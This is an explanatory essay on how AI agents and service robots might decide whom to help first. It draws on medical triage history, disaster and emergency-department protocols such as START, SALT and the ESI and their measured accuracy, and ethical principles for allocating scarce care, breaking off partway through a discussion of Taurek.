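# How an AI agent should decide whom to help first, and how to test its choices

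## What it means for an agent to decide whom to help first

A service robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her, to a bathroom when Bob, an elderly man, stops it and asks to be taken to the pharmacy. It can guide only one person at a time. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) builds a decision procedure around this scene because both people have a fair claim: Alice's errand is urgent and she asked first, while Bob's age may make waiting hard on him. Engineers have mostly treated such interruptions as a scheduling problem, but a robot that minimises its walking distance chooses who waits without considering either claim.

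In medicine, triage means sorting people by priority for help when helpers cannot attend to everyone at once. Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, set three conditions for the term in its strict sense: help must be at least modestly scarce, a health worker must assess each person, and that worker must follow an established plan. They distinguish triage from rationing, which is any system for sharing out too little of something (fuel cards in wartime, for instance), and from allocation, which need not involve scarcity (a host allocates seats at dinner). The mall robot practises triage only in an extended sense, since no health worker examines anyone, but the structure of its choice is much the same. An agent, meaning a robot or program that selects its own next action, therefore faces most of the questions that doctors have argued over for two centuries.

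### Acuity, need and capacity to benefit

Acuity is how urgently a person's condition requires care. The *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition*, from the Emergency Nurses Association (ENA), ties it to how physically stable the patient is and how likely they are to get worse. Capacity to benefit is how much better a person will fare with help than without it. The two are often both high or both low, but they can differ sharply. A patient with unsurvivable burns has the highest acuity on the ward but almost no capacity to benefit. A patient with a dislocated shoulder can wait, but will benefit greatly from a few minutes' treatment.

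Need is hard to define. Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, counts five meanings in health care: an immediate threat to life, a shortfall from good health now, a shortfall over a lifetime, a capacity to benefit now, and a capacity to benefit over a lifetime. He argues that a usable concept has to combine shortfall with capacity to benefit. Capacity alone is not enough, because two patients may gain equally from treatment while one is far sicker, and most people would say the sicker one needs it more.

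Combining shortfall and possible benefit into one measure of need creates a difficulty. Herlitz imagines Anna, whose spinal injury will leave her paralysed without treatment that would cure her, and Ben, who has severe schizophrenia that treatment can ease only slightly. If Anna has a shortfall of 20 and a possible benefit of 20, and Ben has a shortfall of 50 and a possible benefit of 5, the best available formula might rate their needs as equal. Charles has Anna's injury and also a bruised shoulder, so he needs help slightly more than she does. If Anna's and Ben's needs are equal, Charles must also need help more than Ben, but it is hard to believe that a bruise could settle the comparison between paralysis and schizophrenia. Herlitz concludes that need is partly indeterminate, meaning that for some pairs of people it is not true that one is needier, nor that they are equally needy. An instruction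 to "help the neediest first" therefore leaves some pairs undecided, and a program that ranks them anyway applies a weighting that the instruction did not contain.

Rankings can also be wrong. Under-triage, which is ranking a person as less urgent than their condition warrants, harms that person. Over-triage, which is ranking a person as more urgent than their condition warrants, mostly harms everyone else. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* explains that immediate care for people who are not critically injured drains resources and can delay treatment for others. Both errors are common even among trained staff. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) cites an audit of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in which the assigned level was too high in 28.9% of cases and too low in 3.3%, or 176,131 people.

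### Order, scarce items and going without

People use "who goes first" for decisions that differ a good deal in what they cost the loser.

Often, the decision affects only the order in which people are helped. In an ordinary emergency department, every patient is eventually treated, and the ranking determines how long each one waits. *Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses* sums up this everyday triage as "doing the best for everyone" and disaster triage as "doing the best for the most". Bob's case is the everyday kind, in which a bad choice by the robot makes him wait some minutes longer.

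Arriving first is a weak reason to get something that people cannot share. Whoever gets the last intensive care bed keeps it from the next patient, perhaps for days. Iserson and Moskop note that such beds are supposed to go to those who can benefit most from them. In their most awkward example, when the first shipment of penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, US military physicians gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea rather than to soldiers with infected wounds, because it would return those with gonorrhoea to duty.

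An agent may also have to decide that someone will go without treatment. Disaster plans use the category "expectant" for people whom the triage officer judges unlikely to survive with the resources at hand, and who get comfort care first. The judgement depends on those resources, so it can change when more help arrives. *Disaster Medicine Triage* (International Emergency Medicine Education Project, 2024) reports that most disaster decisions concern what level of treatment a casualty should receive, and that responders rarely propose giving none. A test that only asks an agent whom to save and whom to let die therefore covers the rarest of these choices, and good answers are weak evidence of how the agent would run a waiting room.

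### From Larrey to the emergency department

Armies had no systematic way of sorting their wounded until the eighteenth century. When Dominique-Jean Larrey joined the French Army of the Rhine as a surgeon in 1792, the custom was to leave casualties where they fell until the fighting stopped. *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)* (Turner and Shah, 2024) puts the usual delay at 24 to 36 hours. Larrey's "flying ambulances", light horse-drawn wagons carrying surgical supplies, cut this to about one hour at best. At the field hospital he treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction", and he seems to have applied this rule to colleagues too. A memoir in *Observations on Man in Health and Disease*, by a man who met Larrey at Waterloo, describes a medical colleague who arrived at the ambulance with a slight wound and was told that there was room and straw only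 for bad cases, but that he could wait in the stable.

Larrey's rule doesn't account for the fact that the most dangerously wounded man may be past saving. The British naval surgeon John Wilson argued in 1846 that surgeons should first treat patients who need immediate treatment and are likely to survive it, and should defer both those with light wounds and those who will probably die. According to *The Development of Triage*, from the National Museum of Civil War Medicine, the Russian surgeon Nikolay Pirogov similarly sent urgent cases straight to surgery and assigned the mortally wounded to the care of nursing sisters.

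Military doctors first used the word "triage" widely in the First World War, and by then they disagreed about its purpose. According to one surgical manual that Iserson and Moskop quote, a critical patient whose operation would take a long time might have to wait, because the surgeon could save a dozen others in the same time. Other planners wanted the lightly wounded treated first so that they could fight again. The first systematic description of triage in civilian emergency departments dates only from the mid-1960s. Most emergency departments now use a scale with a few levels, while disaster crews use quicker colour-coded methods such as START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment).

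### Where machines now rank people

At disaster scenes, robots and drones search for casualties and estimate how badly hurt they are, so that a few medics can go to the right people first. The medics still provide the hands-on care. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has run a prize competition for such systems. A University of Maryland team won the 2026 final with drones and four-legged Spot robots (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

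In emergency departments, the older tools are statistical models that predict which arrivals will deteriorate. Ashour (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and pooled four of them on adult patients. The models scored 0.874 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that patients who become critically ill always get higher risk scores than those who do not. The models separated these two groups well, but Ashour cautions that this does not establish better outcomes for patients. Some tools are already in use at the triage desk. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI aid identified patients needing critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department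 faster.

Language models, AI systems that learn from text and answer in words, are newer to this work. Hospitals have begun to test chatbots that decide who should be seen first, according to Alexander (2026) in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Much of the sorting now happens before anyone reaches a hospital, because laypeople increasingly ask language models whether they need to go, a trend Bontrup (2026) notes in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*. A model answering that question may never compare two patients, but it still ranks people, because everyone it sends to the emergency department joins a queue.

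Assistive robots in public and care settings are the least medical case. Ng (2026), in *Designing for Disagreement*, describes a guide robot in a crowded station that can attend to only one person at a time. A tourist wants directions, and a distressed traveller has lost a wallet. Staff could set the robot to put urgent needs first, follow the order of the queue, or favour vulnerable people. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) considers robots that run on language models and must choose which of two people to assist in a hotel lobby or a museum. It warns that the task itself implies that some people deserve help more, which is troubling without a reason such as a disability. The evidence here is thin, because Reichert and colleagues tested their mall robot only in simulation and Ng's station is a thought experiment.

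### Values and ignorance behind the same ranking

Suppose four soldiers reach one surgeon at the same time. The first has a head wound that will kill him even with treatment. The second is bleeding from the thigh, and ten minutes' work will save him. The third has a belly wound that is survivable but needs three hours of surgery. The fourth has a broken finger and could return to his unit tomorrow. Under Larrey's rule, the surgeon treats the head wound first. Under Wilson's, he starts with the thigh or belly wound and leaves the head wound and broken finger until later. The First World War manual puts the thigh wound ahead of the belly wound, and the planners who wanted men back in the line would start with the broken finger.

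The facts about the four men are the same under every rule. The rules differ only in how much weight the surgeon gives to each person and each outcome, such as the worst injury, the number of lives, or the strength of the army. Moskop and Iserson (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, make the same observation about whole systems, since a disaster plan may aim to save the most lives and a military plan to return the most soldiers to combat. An agent's ranking can likewise reveal its values, meaning the set of weights that best accounts for its choices, whether or not it cares about anything.

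A system still prioritizes some people over others when nobody chooses the weights. Basu points out that a system that refused to sort people would in effect sort them by who came first or shouted loudest, and Ng argues that any unstated default commits the system to someone's idea of fairness.

A single choice, however, reveals little about how an agent weighs people's claims, as the mall robot shows. In the procedure of Reichert and colleagues, each user rates from 1 to 5 how much precedence different kinds of people should have, and the robot adds up the ratings that apply to each user. Bob gives 5 to people with a small child, 3 to people in urgency and 4 to the elderly. By his ratings, Alice, who has a small child and an urgent need, scores 8, and Bob, who is elderly, scores 4. Alice's ratings also favour her, by 7 to 2, so the robot stays with her. If Bob had given 1 to people with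 a small child and 5 to the elderly, his ratings would have favoured him by 5 to 4. Because the two users disagreed, the robot would have fallen back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served, and would still have stayed with Alice. An observer would see the same behaviour both times, so working out the weights takes many deliberately varied cases.

Ignorance can also make it hard to tell which priorities an agent is following. If the surgeon walks past the soldier with the belly wound, he may be following the manual and saving his hours for others, or he may be following Larrey and have mistaken the wound for a scratch. An agent makes an error of knowledge when it gets the facts wrong, and an error of value when it gets the facts right but weighs people or outcomes badly. Both errors can produce the same ranking, but better diagnosis can correct only the first, and new priorities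 only the second.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate the two in a real failure. An earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies in a set of written cases. It advised some patients with life-threatening conditions, such as diabetic ketoacidosis, to be seen within a day or two. Yamin and colleagues took GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and asked it in one query how likely the patient was to need emergency care and in a separate query what the patient should do. Its probabilities were good, which suggests that the failure did not come from a lack of medical knowledge. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before, all the models they tested scored 0.95 to 0.99 at separating emergencies from other cases. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini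 that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral (which they call a cost ratio), the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

Much of the failure probably came from how the service weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals, but some of it did not. Even allowing for its reluctance to refer people, the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probability estimates would have made possible, and no single weighting can account for that shortfall. Yamin and colleagues could not rerun the service because its exact configuration is not public, and their main comparison rests on 64 emergency cases.

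Their method is still a workable start for a tester, who can record what the agent believes about each person separately from whom it chooses. The tester can instead state the facts in the case, for example that both patients will die within the hour without surgery and that either would survive with it, so that the agent has nothing left to diagnose. This works only if the agent accepts those facts, so a careful tester will also ask it to state each patient's chances.

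## Choosing a sorting protocol

Designers of a triage agent seldom need to invent a ranking, because emergency services already sort people by written protocols. A protocol uses a few observations to place each person in a colour-coded category, and responders then treat and transport people category by category. At a disaster scene, the local crews' protocol is the sensible default, because people who never saw the assessment will act on the colour the agent assigns. The meanings of the colours vary between services. *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), a report by an American expert committee, notes that some systems mark dying patients blue, a colour that has also been used for people who need decontamination.

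The protocols also differ in what a responder must observe and in who ends up waiting.

### START and JumpSTART

Staff at a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised START in 1983 for rescuers with basic first-aid skills. The responder works through five checks and stops at the first one that yields a colour:

1. **Walking.** The responder tells everyone who can walk to go to a designated area, and marks them green.
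2. **Breathing.** If a person is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. Someone who still does not breathe is black, and someone who starts again is red.
3. **Breathing rate.** Anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute is red.
4. **Circulation.** Anyone with no pulse at the wrist, or with a capillary refill time of more than 2 seconds, is red. Capillary refill is the time that colour takes to return to the skin after the responder presses on it.
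5. **Commands.** Anyone who cannot follow a simple command is red. Everyone left is yellow.

CHEMM's *JumpSTART Pediatric Triage Algorithm*, from a US government site on chemical emergencies, defines the colours by how long a person can wait. Red means survival depends on care within minutes, or an hour at most. Yellow covers serious injuries that are unlikely to get much worse over several hours, and green covers injuries that are unlikely to get worse over days. Black is for people unlikely to survive given their injuries, the care available, or both. But START tags people black only if they have stopped breathing, so a person who is certain to die but still breathing is tagged red or yellow, even though they fit this definition of black.

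The START flowchart has one branch for fewer than 30 breaths a minute and another for more than 30, but none for exactly 30. A human responder would hardly notice this gap, but anyone programming the rules has to choose a branch. In *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment*, Bhalla, Frey and colleagues (2015) applied START to hospital records and counted 30 as too fast.

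Healthy young children breathe faster than adults, so START's limit of 30 breaths a minute would mark many of them red. Lou Romig, an emergency paediatrician in Miami, created JumpSTART in 1995 for children up to about the age of eight. It marks a child red for breathing fewer than 15 or more than 45 times a minute. It also replaces the command test, which a toddler would fail, with a check of whether the child is alert or responds appropriately to voice or pain. Most importantly, if a child is not breathing and opening the airway does not help, the responder feels for a pulse and, if there is one, gives five rescue breaths. A child who then starts to breathe is marked red, whereas START would have marked the same child black without rescue breaths.

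### SALT

*Mass Casualty Triage* reviews nine existing systems, finds that none had enough evidence to serve as a national standard, and combines parts of them into a new one called SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport). The responder first shouts for people who can walk to go to a designated place, and for people who cannot walk but need help to wave. The responder then assesses those who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding, followed by those who waved and finally those who walked. The initial sort assigns no colours, so that responders do not mark walkers green before examining them, since some have injuries that need prompt treatment.

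The individual assessment starts with treatment. A responder with the necessary training and supplies stops major bleeding, opens the airway, releases air trapped under pressure in the chest, or injects an antidote to a chemical agent. A child who is not breathing may get two rescue breaths. The responder then assigns a category, using the questions in the University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage Handout*. The responder classes anyone still not breathing as dead. For everyone else, the responder checks whether the person obeys commands or moves purposefully, has a pulse in a limb, is free of respiratory distress, and has no uncontrolled major bleeding. A person who passes all four checks is minimal (green) if their injuries are minor and delayed (yellow) if not. A person who fails any check is immediate (red) if the responder judges them likely to survive given current resources,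 and expectant if not. The committee chose grey for the expectant category.

Responders should return to grey patients as more help arrives, to resuscitate them or make them comfortable. A responder who cannot judge someone's chances of survival can skip the grey category and mark the person red until somebody with more training reassesses them.

### The British tools

In 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) in England replaced its older triage tools with two new ones. NHS England's *Major incident triage tools*, a letter to hospital chiefs, assigns Ten Second Triage to anyone who reaches casualties before the clinical response arrives, including police officers and firefighters. NHS responders use the Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT). Both tools sort the living into P1, P2 and P3, which roughly match red, yellow and green.

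NHS England's *Ten Second Triage tool* does not require responders to count anything or check a pulse. People who can walk are P3. People with severe bleeding are P1 and get pressure, a tourniquet or wound packing. People who can talk are P1 if they have a penetrating injury to the front or back, and P2 otherwise. People who cannot talk but are breathing are P1 and go into the recovery position. Responders label everyone else "not breathing", because under the tool only a registered health professional may declare death. These people get cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if resources allow.

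Asking about penetrating injuries corrects a known weakness of sorting by pulse and breathing. A person with a stab wound to the chest can look well for some time while bleeding internally, where no tourniquet can help. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the 2015 Paris attacks in which patients with such central wounds typically ranked too low, while those with external bleeding that pressure could stop often ranked too high.

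NHS England's *NHS Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT)* (2023) brings back the measurements. The responder first treats any catastrophic bleeding and marks that person P1. People who can walk are P3, and those who do not breathe after the responder opens the airway are marked dead. Anyone who does not respond to a voice is P1, as is any child aged two or under not yet sorted. The rest are P1 if they breathe fewer than 12 or more than 23 times a minute or have a heart rate of 100 or more, and P2 otherwise. These limits are much stricter than START's. An adult who cannot walk but is alert, has a wrist pulse and breathes 26 times a minute is yellow under START and P1 under the MITT.

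The two British tools also check for bleeding and walking in opposite orders. A man who walks towards the responder with blood pouring from his arm is P1 under the MITT but P3 under a literal reading of Ten Second Triage. A police officer would presumably apply a tourniquet anyway, but a program that follows the steps exactly would send the man to the waiting area.

### The Emergency Severity Index

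Emergency departments have more time and better equipment, and most of their patients are not in danger. More than 70% of those in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) describes the index's five levels in its instructions to a language model. Level 1 is for patients who need a physician immediately, such as those who are unresponsive or have no pulse. Level 2 covers high-risk situations, including new confusion, severe pain or distress, and unstable vital signs. Nurses assign stable patients to the other levels by how many kinds of resource they expect each patient to need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4, and none for level 5.

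In its lower half, the ESI sorts patients by expected workload, which helps a department direct simple cases to a faster area. Blood tests, X-rays and intravenous fluids count as resources, while crutches, splints and tablets do not. A stable patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray therefore ranks above one who needs only the X-ray, even if neither is in more danger. An agent that read level 3 as "sicker than level 4" would be wrong. According to *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025), the handbook sets time limits only for level 1 patients, who should be seen at once, and level 2 patients, who should be seen within 10 minutes.

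### Six casualties under START and SALT

Suppose there is an explosion at a factory. Two responders arrive with one ambulance, and the nearest burns unit is hours away. The table lists six invented adults, chosen to show where START and SALT differ.

| Injury | What the responder finds | START | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken forearm, bone through the skin | Walks when told to | Green | Yellow |
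| Sprained ankle and panic | Cannot walk; 34 breaths a minute; wrist pulse; obeys commands; talks in full sentences | Red | Green |
| Deep groin wound | Cannot walk; 26 breaths a minute; wrist pulse; obeys commands; still bleeding heavily through the packing | Yellow | Red |
| Head injury | 14 breaths a minute; wrist pulse; no response to commands and no purposeful movement | Red | Red |
| Broken neck | Not breathing, even with the airway open | Black | Black |
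| Burns over almost the whole body | Cannot walk; 36 laboured breaths a minute; wrist pulse; obeys commands | Red | Grey |

Most of the disagreements arise because the protocols use different facts. START has no colour rule for bleeding as such, so the man with the groin wound stays yellow until he has lost enough blood to fail one of its checks. Under START, the responder marks the walker green without examining his arm. START also uses breathing rate regardless of its cause, so the patient with the sprained ankle, who is breathing fast from panic, ranks ahead of the man with the groin wound. SALT avoids these mistakes by relying on the responder's judgement, but a responder who mistook the panic for respiratory distress would mark the ankle patient red under SALT too.

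The burned man is different because the two protocols could place him in different categories even when applied to the same facts. START ranks him by acuity, so he is red because he is breathing too fast. Under SALT, capacity to benefit can override acuity when help is short, which reflects a value judgement that a person whom the available help probably cannot save should wait behind people whom it can. The committee's reason was that effort spent on patients with little chance of survival may lead to the deaths of others who have to wait. START contains the opposite judgement, perhaps only because its designers wanted a rule that needed no prognosis. If ten ambulances and a burns team were standing by, a responder using SALT might well apply the same value judgement and mark the man red, because his chances would be better.

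Responders using SALT consider a patient's chance of survival only if the patient fails at least one of four checks. Shortly after the explosion, the burned man might have been breathing comfortably and would then have passed all four. Because his injuries are not minor, he would have been tagged yellow under SALT, and also under START if he was taking fewer than 30 breaths a minute. If an agent should recognise hopeless injuries early, it needs an instruction that is in neither flowchart.

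The protocols disagree less dramatically on real patients. When Bhalla and colleagues applied both to the same 100 trauma patients, START classified 66 as green, 22 as yellow, 9 as red and 3 as black, while SALT classified 76 as green, 10 as yellow, 11 as red and 3 as black or grey. So the protocols differed mainly over who was green and who was yellow.

### How accurate the disaster protocols are

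A protocol can fail because its rules are poor or because people misapply them. To test the rules, researchers usually use the records of past trauma patients to compare the colour each patient would have received with what happened to that patient. Bhalla and colleagues did this for 100 patients at an Ohio hospital, counting patients as truly red if they had surgery, a transfusion, a chest tube or a procedure on their blood vessels within 12 hours of arriving. START gave 55 patients the right colour, but ranked 33 too low and 12 too high. SALT got 65 right, but ranked 30 too low and 5 too high. Of the 29 truly red patients, START identified 4 and SALT 6.

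Those last figures were measured against a harsh standard, since a patient can be stable at the roadside and still have an operation 11 hours later. The researchers also had to infer pulses from blood pressure readings and guess from ambulance notes who could walk. *Mass Casualty Triage* describes an earlier study by Garner and colleagues, which tested how well START identified critical injuries in 1,144 trauma patients. Its sensitivity, the share of people needing urgent help whom the protocol ranks as urgent, was 85%. Its specificity, the share of the others whom it correctly ranks lower, was 86%. The gap between 4 in 29 and 85% probably reflects different definitions of a correct answer more than different patients. The committee noted that the field had no accepted definition.

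The MITT shows how much the choice of definition matters. It derives from an earlier British tool, the MPTT-24, and NHS England reports in its letter to hospitals that the MITT misses fewer patients who need lifesaving treatment than other tools do. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a 2025 guideline review, includes a study that applied several tools to 195,709 trauma patients and checked how well they predicted death. On the scale used in Ashour's review, START scored 0.80 among patients aged 16 to 64, while the MPTT-24 scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The two results are compatible because treatment could not have saved everyone who died. The need for treatment is the more relevant test for deciding whom to help first, but a designer who compared the tools only on how well they predict death would reject the MPTT-24.

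JumpSTART has the weakest record. *Paediatric major incident triage* applied 11 tools to the records of 4,962 injured British children to find those who urgently needed major surgery or resuscitation. JumpSTART's sensitivity was 35.5% in children aged four to eight and 28.5% in younger ones. Adult START reached 60% in children under eight, and the best tool, a British military one for adults, reached 75.7%. In a South African study of 3,461 children, which the SALT committee reviewed, JumpSTART's sensitivity was 3.2%. Adult tools may do better partly because their limits flag many children who are breathing at a normal rate for their age, and some of those children are badly hurt. None of these children were disaster casualties, and the records cannot show whether rescue breaths would have saved a child whom START marks black. Even so, an agent that switches to JumpSTART for every small child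 will probably miss more serious injuries than one that does not.

Evidence from real disasters is scarce. After a train crash in the United States in 2002, Kahn and colleagues compared the START tags of 132 patients with their outcomes. Responders had tagged 64 correctly (48%), 65 too high and 3 too low. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, a review of people using START, reports that START identified 100% of the truly red patients in the same crash, but the confidence interval runs from 16% to 100% because there were so few of them. The crash mainly illustrates over-triage. The SALT committee cites a review by Frykberg which found that patient outcomes worsened almost in proportion to over-triage.

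People follow protocols better than these outcomes might suggest. In the simulated disasters studied in *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, first responders gave 83.6% of casualties the expected category, rated 12.6% too high, and rated 3.7% too low. Training helps. In one study of START, the average score of 109 emergency workers on a written test rose from 55% to 75% after a two-hour class.

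Park and colleagues tested the British tools on a mock attack with 37 casualties, most of them actors. Crews of ten, with a leader, had to sort everyone and treat those who needed it. With Ten Second Triage they averaged about 10 seconds per casualty, and police and firefighters were as quick as ambulance staff. The single crew that used the MITT alone took about 40 seconds per casualty. The last casualty who needed lifesaving treatment got it after 1,377 seconds in that run, compared with 158 to 416 seconds in the Ten Second Triage runs. Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.3% for Ten Second Triage and 79.3% for the MITT.

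The speed advantage is large enough to be believable, but the comparison favours the newer tool. The MITT-only run came first, before anyone knew the scene. Its crew had 15 minutes of training, while the crews using Ten Second Triage had 30. Two of the later runs also used twice as many responders. Several of the researchers had helped to develop Ten Second Triage.

The exercises tested whether people chose the category the organisers had assigned, while the hospital records showed whether the category matched the patient's later needs. Some language models may come close to 100% on the first kind of test when given written START cases. But even a machine that scored 100% could rank a large share of real casualties wrongly, because it would reproduce every error in START itself.

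### How accurate the ESI is

Wandl and colleagues pooled studies of the ESI from a set of 27, covering 510,777 patients. Its sensitivity was about 82%, whether the researchers defined critically ill patients as those who soon died or those who went to intensive care. Nurses using it therefore gave a low priority to nearly one in five critically ill patients. Results varied widely between studies, with sensitivity for deaths ranging from 46% to 100%.

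The audit of 5.3 million visits that Basu cites is much larger than all of these together. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers visits to one hospital network in northern California from 2016 to 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses defined the correct level by the care each patient went on to receive, such as a drug for a life-threatening condition, a breathing tube or a set of tests. A computer applied those definitions to every record, and clinicians who checked 200 records agreed with the computer 96% of the time.

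Two findings from this study are easy to confuse because both are about a third. The over-triage and under-triage that Basu reports add up to 32.2% of all visits. Among patients who turned out to need critical treatment, 34.1% had been assigned level 3, 4 or 5, including stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs and patients with septic shock at level 3. The patients who needed lifesaving treatment within their first hour should all have been at level 1, but 46.8% were at level 2 and 14.1% were at level 3, 4 or 5. The drop to level 2 may matter little in practice, since those patients should also be seen within minutes.

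Error rates differed by race and sex. Before any adjustment, nurses under-triaged (ranked too low) about 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients, and 3.7% of men and 3.0% of women. After Sax and colleagues adjusted for age, vital signs, other illnesses, the hospital and other factors, Black patients still had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, and women had a 19% lower risk than men. Black men had a 41.0% higher risk than White women. Asian and Hispanic patients did not differ reliably from White patients on this measure.

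Black patients were also 4.6% more likely to be ranked too high, and Black men were 9.9% more likely than White women. Nurses therefore sorted Black patients less accurately in both directions, and the disparity was larger for the harmful error of ranking them too low. The records don't show why. The study may also have missed some of these errors, because the computer could have counted a low rank as correct if doctors later undertreated the patient. An agent that learns from such records will learn the nurses' errors along with their skill. The study covered version 4 of the ESI, and Sax and colleagues could not assess the effect of the guidance on bias added in the current version 5 handbook.

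### What a machine must sense and what it must judge

The protocols assume that whoever does the sorting is a person with eyes, hands and some common sense. A robot or program may lack one or more of these, and the best protocol for it depends partly on which ones it lacks.

| Protocol | What the agent must detect or measure | What it must judge |
|---|---|---|
| START | Walking, breathing rate, wrist pulse or capillary refill, obeying commands | Very little |
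| JumpSTART | The same, with a check of alertness in place of commands | Whether the person is a child; whether a response suits the child's age |
| SALT | Movement, breathing, pulse, bleeding | Respiratory distress, minor injury, chance of survival |
| Ten Second Triage | Walking, talking, breathing, severe bleeding, penetrating wounds | How much bleeding is severe |
| MITT | Bleeding, walking, response to voice, breathing rate, heart rate | How much bleeding is catastrophic; whether a child is over two |
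| ESI | Symptoms, history, vital signs | Whether the situation is high-risk; which resources the patient will need |

START and the MITT may suit a machine because they rely on counting, which machines do easily. A drone could broadcast the order to walk and detect who moves, and a camera could count breaths if it had a clear view of the chest. The circulation check is harder. Checking a wrist pulse requires touch or a reliable substitute, and the SALT committee warned that capillary refill is impossible to read in the dark and can mislead when the casualty is cold or has been exposed to certain chemicals. Voice commands can also mislead, because a deaf person, a small child or someone with a mental disability may not respond. START's final check tags such people red, whereas SALT only sends the responder to them sooner.

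Ten Second Triage requires no measurements, but it may suit a drone badly because finding a stab wound in someone's back means moving clothes and perhaps rolling the person over. It also combines sorting with treatment, as SALT does. Under SALT, the colour can depend on whether a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding, so a machine that cannot apply one has to report to somebody who can, or assign a colour to a person whose condition is about to change. A language model that reads a written report can apply any of the rules, but it depends entirely on what someone else noticed and wrote down.

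None of the flowcharts has a branch for a missing reading. A sensor may fail to find a pulse because the person has none or because a thick sleeve is in the way. If the agent treated every failed reading as an absent pulse, it would wrongly put many people in the red category, but if it assumed a normal pulse, it would leave some people in shock waiting. The designer has to choose between these errors or have the agent mark the reading as unknown and ask a human to check.

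START and SALT also have no rule for ranking people within a colour, although, as the committee acknowledged, some will need treatment sooner than others. In the factory example, SALT makes both the man with the groin wound and the man with the head injury red, and the ambulance may have room for only one. New York's fire department reduces the problem by adding an orange category between red and yellow. The Sacco Triage Method uses a computer to calculate a numerical priority from each person's condition and the resources available. Its creators found in simulations that more patients would survive than under START, though each assessment would take about 15 seconds longer. However, they tested the method with the same panel of experts that had helped to build it.

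Numerical scores make ties rarer, but someone has to set the weights. A designer who stays with colours still needs a rule for choosing between the two red men. The agent could take the one who will die sooner without surgery, the one more likely to survive with it, or the one it assessed first. Without a rule, who gets the place in the ambulance may depend on the order in which the software happens to list the casualties.

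## Choosing the principle behind the ranking

Sorting protocols leave ties, as when the two men in the red category at the factory need the same place in the ambulance. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) examines eight principles that could decide such cases.

Persad and colleagues distinguish insufficient principles from flawed ones. An insufficient principle leaves out something that matters, but it can still be part of a good system. A flawed principle lets something irrelevant affect who gets help, which makes any system that includes it flawed too.

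### Three patients and one ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients who will all die without it. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Age | Chance of surviving with the ventilator | Further years if they survive | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 74 | 80% | 12 | Retired; arrived second |
| Nadia | 48 | 60% | 34 | Nurse at the hospital; arrived first |
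| Tom | 22 | 30% | 56 | Student; arrived last; getting worse fastest |

A doctor who wanted to save the most lives would choose Ruth, who is the most likely to survive. A doctor who wanted to save the most years of life would choose Nadia, because multiplying each patient's chance of survival by the years they stand to gain gives 20.4 years for Nadia, 16.8 for Tom and 9.6 for Ruth. A doctor who put the worst off first would choose Tom, who is both the sickest and the youngest. Nadia would also get the ventilator under first come, first served, or if the hospital favoured people who can go on to help others. A lottery would give each patient a one in three chance of getting the ventilator, and would save 0.57 lives on average, compared with 0.8 if Ruth got it.

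A modest error in the estimate of Tom's chance could reverse Nadia's lead on years of life. If his chance were 40%, his expected gain would be 22.4 years and he would come first. A doctor at the bedside may well be unable to tell 30% from 40%.

### Whether the numbers should count

Saving the most lives seems to need little defence, since each life is valuable and the principle avoids comparing one person's life with another's. Taurek (1977) rejects it in *Should the Numbers Count?*. He imagines that he has a supply of a drug and that six strangers will die without it. One needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

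Taurek's argument starts from a case in which David owns the drug, and most people would agree that David may use it to save himself. If someone told him that five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask "Worse for whom?", since his own death is the worse outcome for him. Taurek argues that if David may save himself, a friend who owned the drug may save David too. But if mere friendship can release someone from a duty to save the five, Taurek doubts that the duty existed. He concludes that an owner who cares equally about all six has no reason to prefer either side, and shows equal concern by giving them equal chances.

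This view rests on Taurek's claim that different people's losses can't be added together. When five people die, none of them loses more than David would, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great. Taurek would count objects when saving them from a fire, because five equally valuable objects are worth more to him than one. But he thinks it is a mistake to count people in the same way, because a death is bad for what it means to the person who dies.

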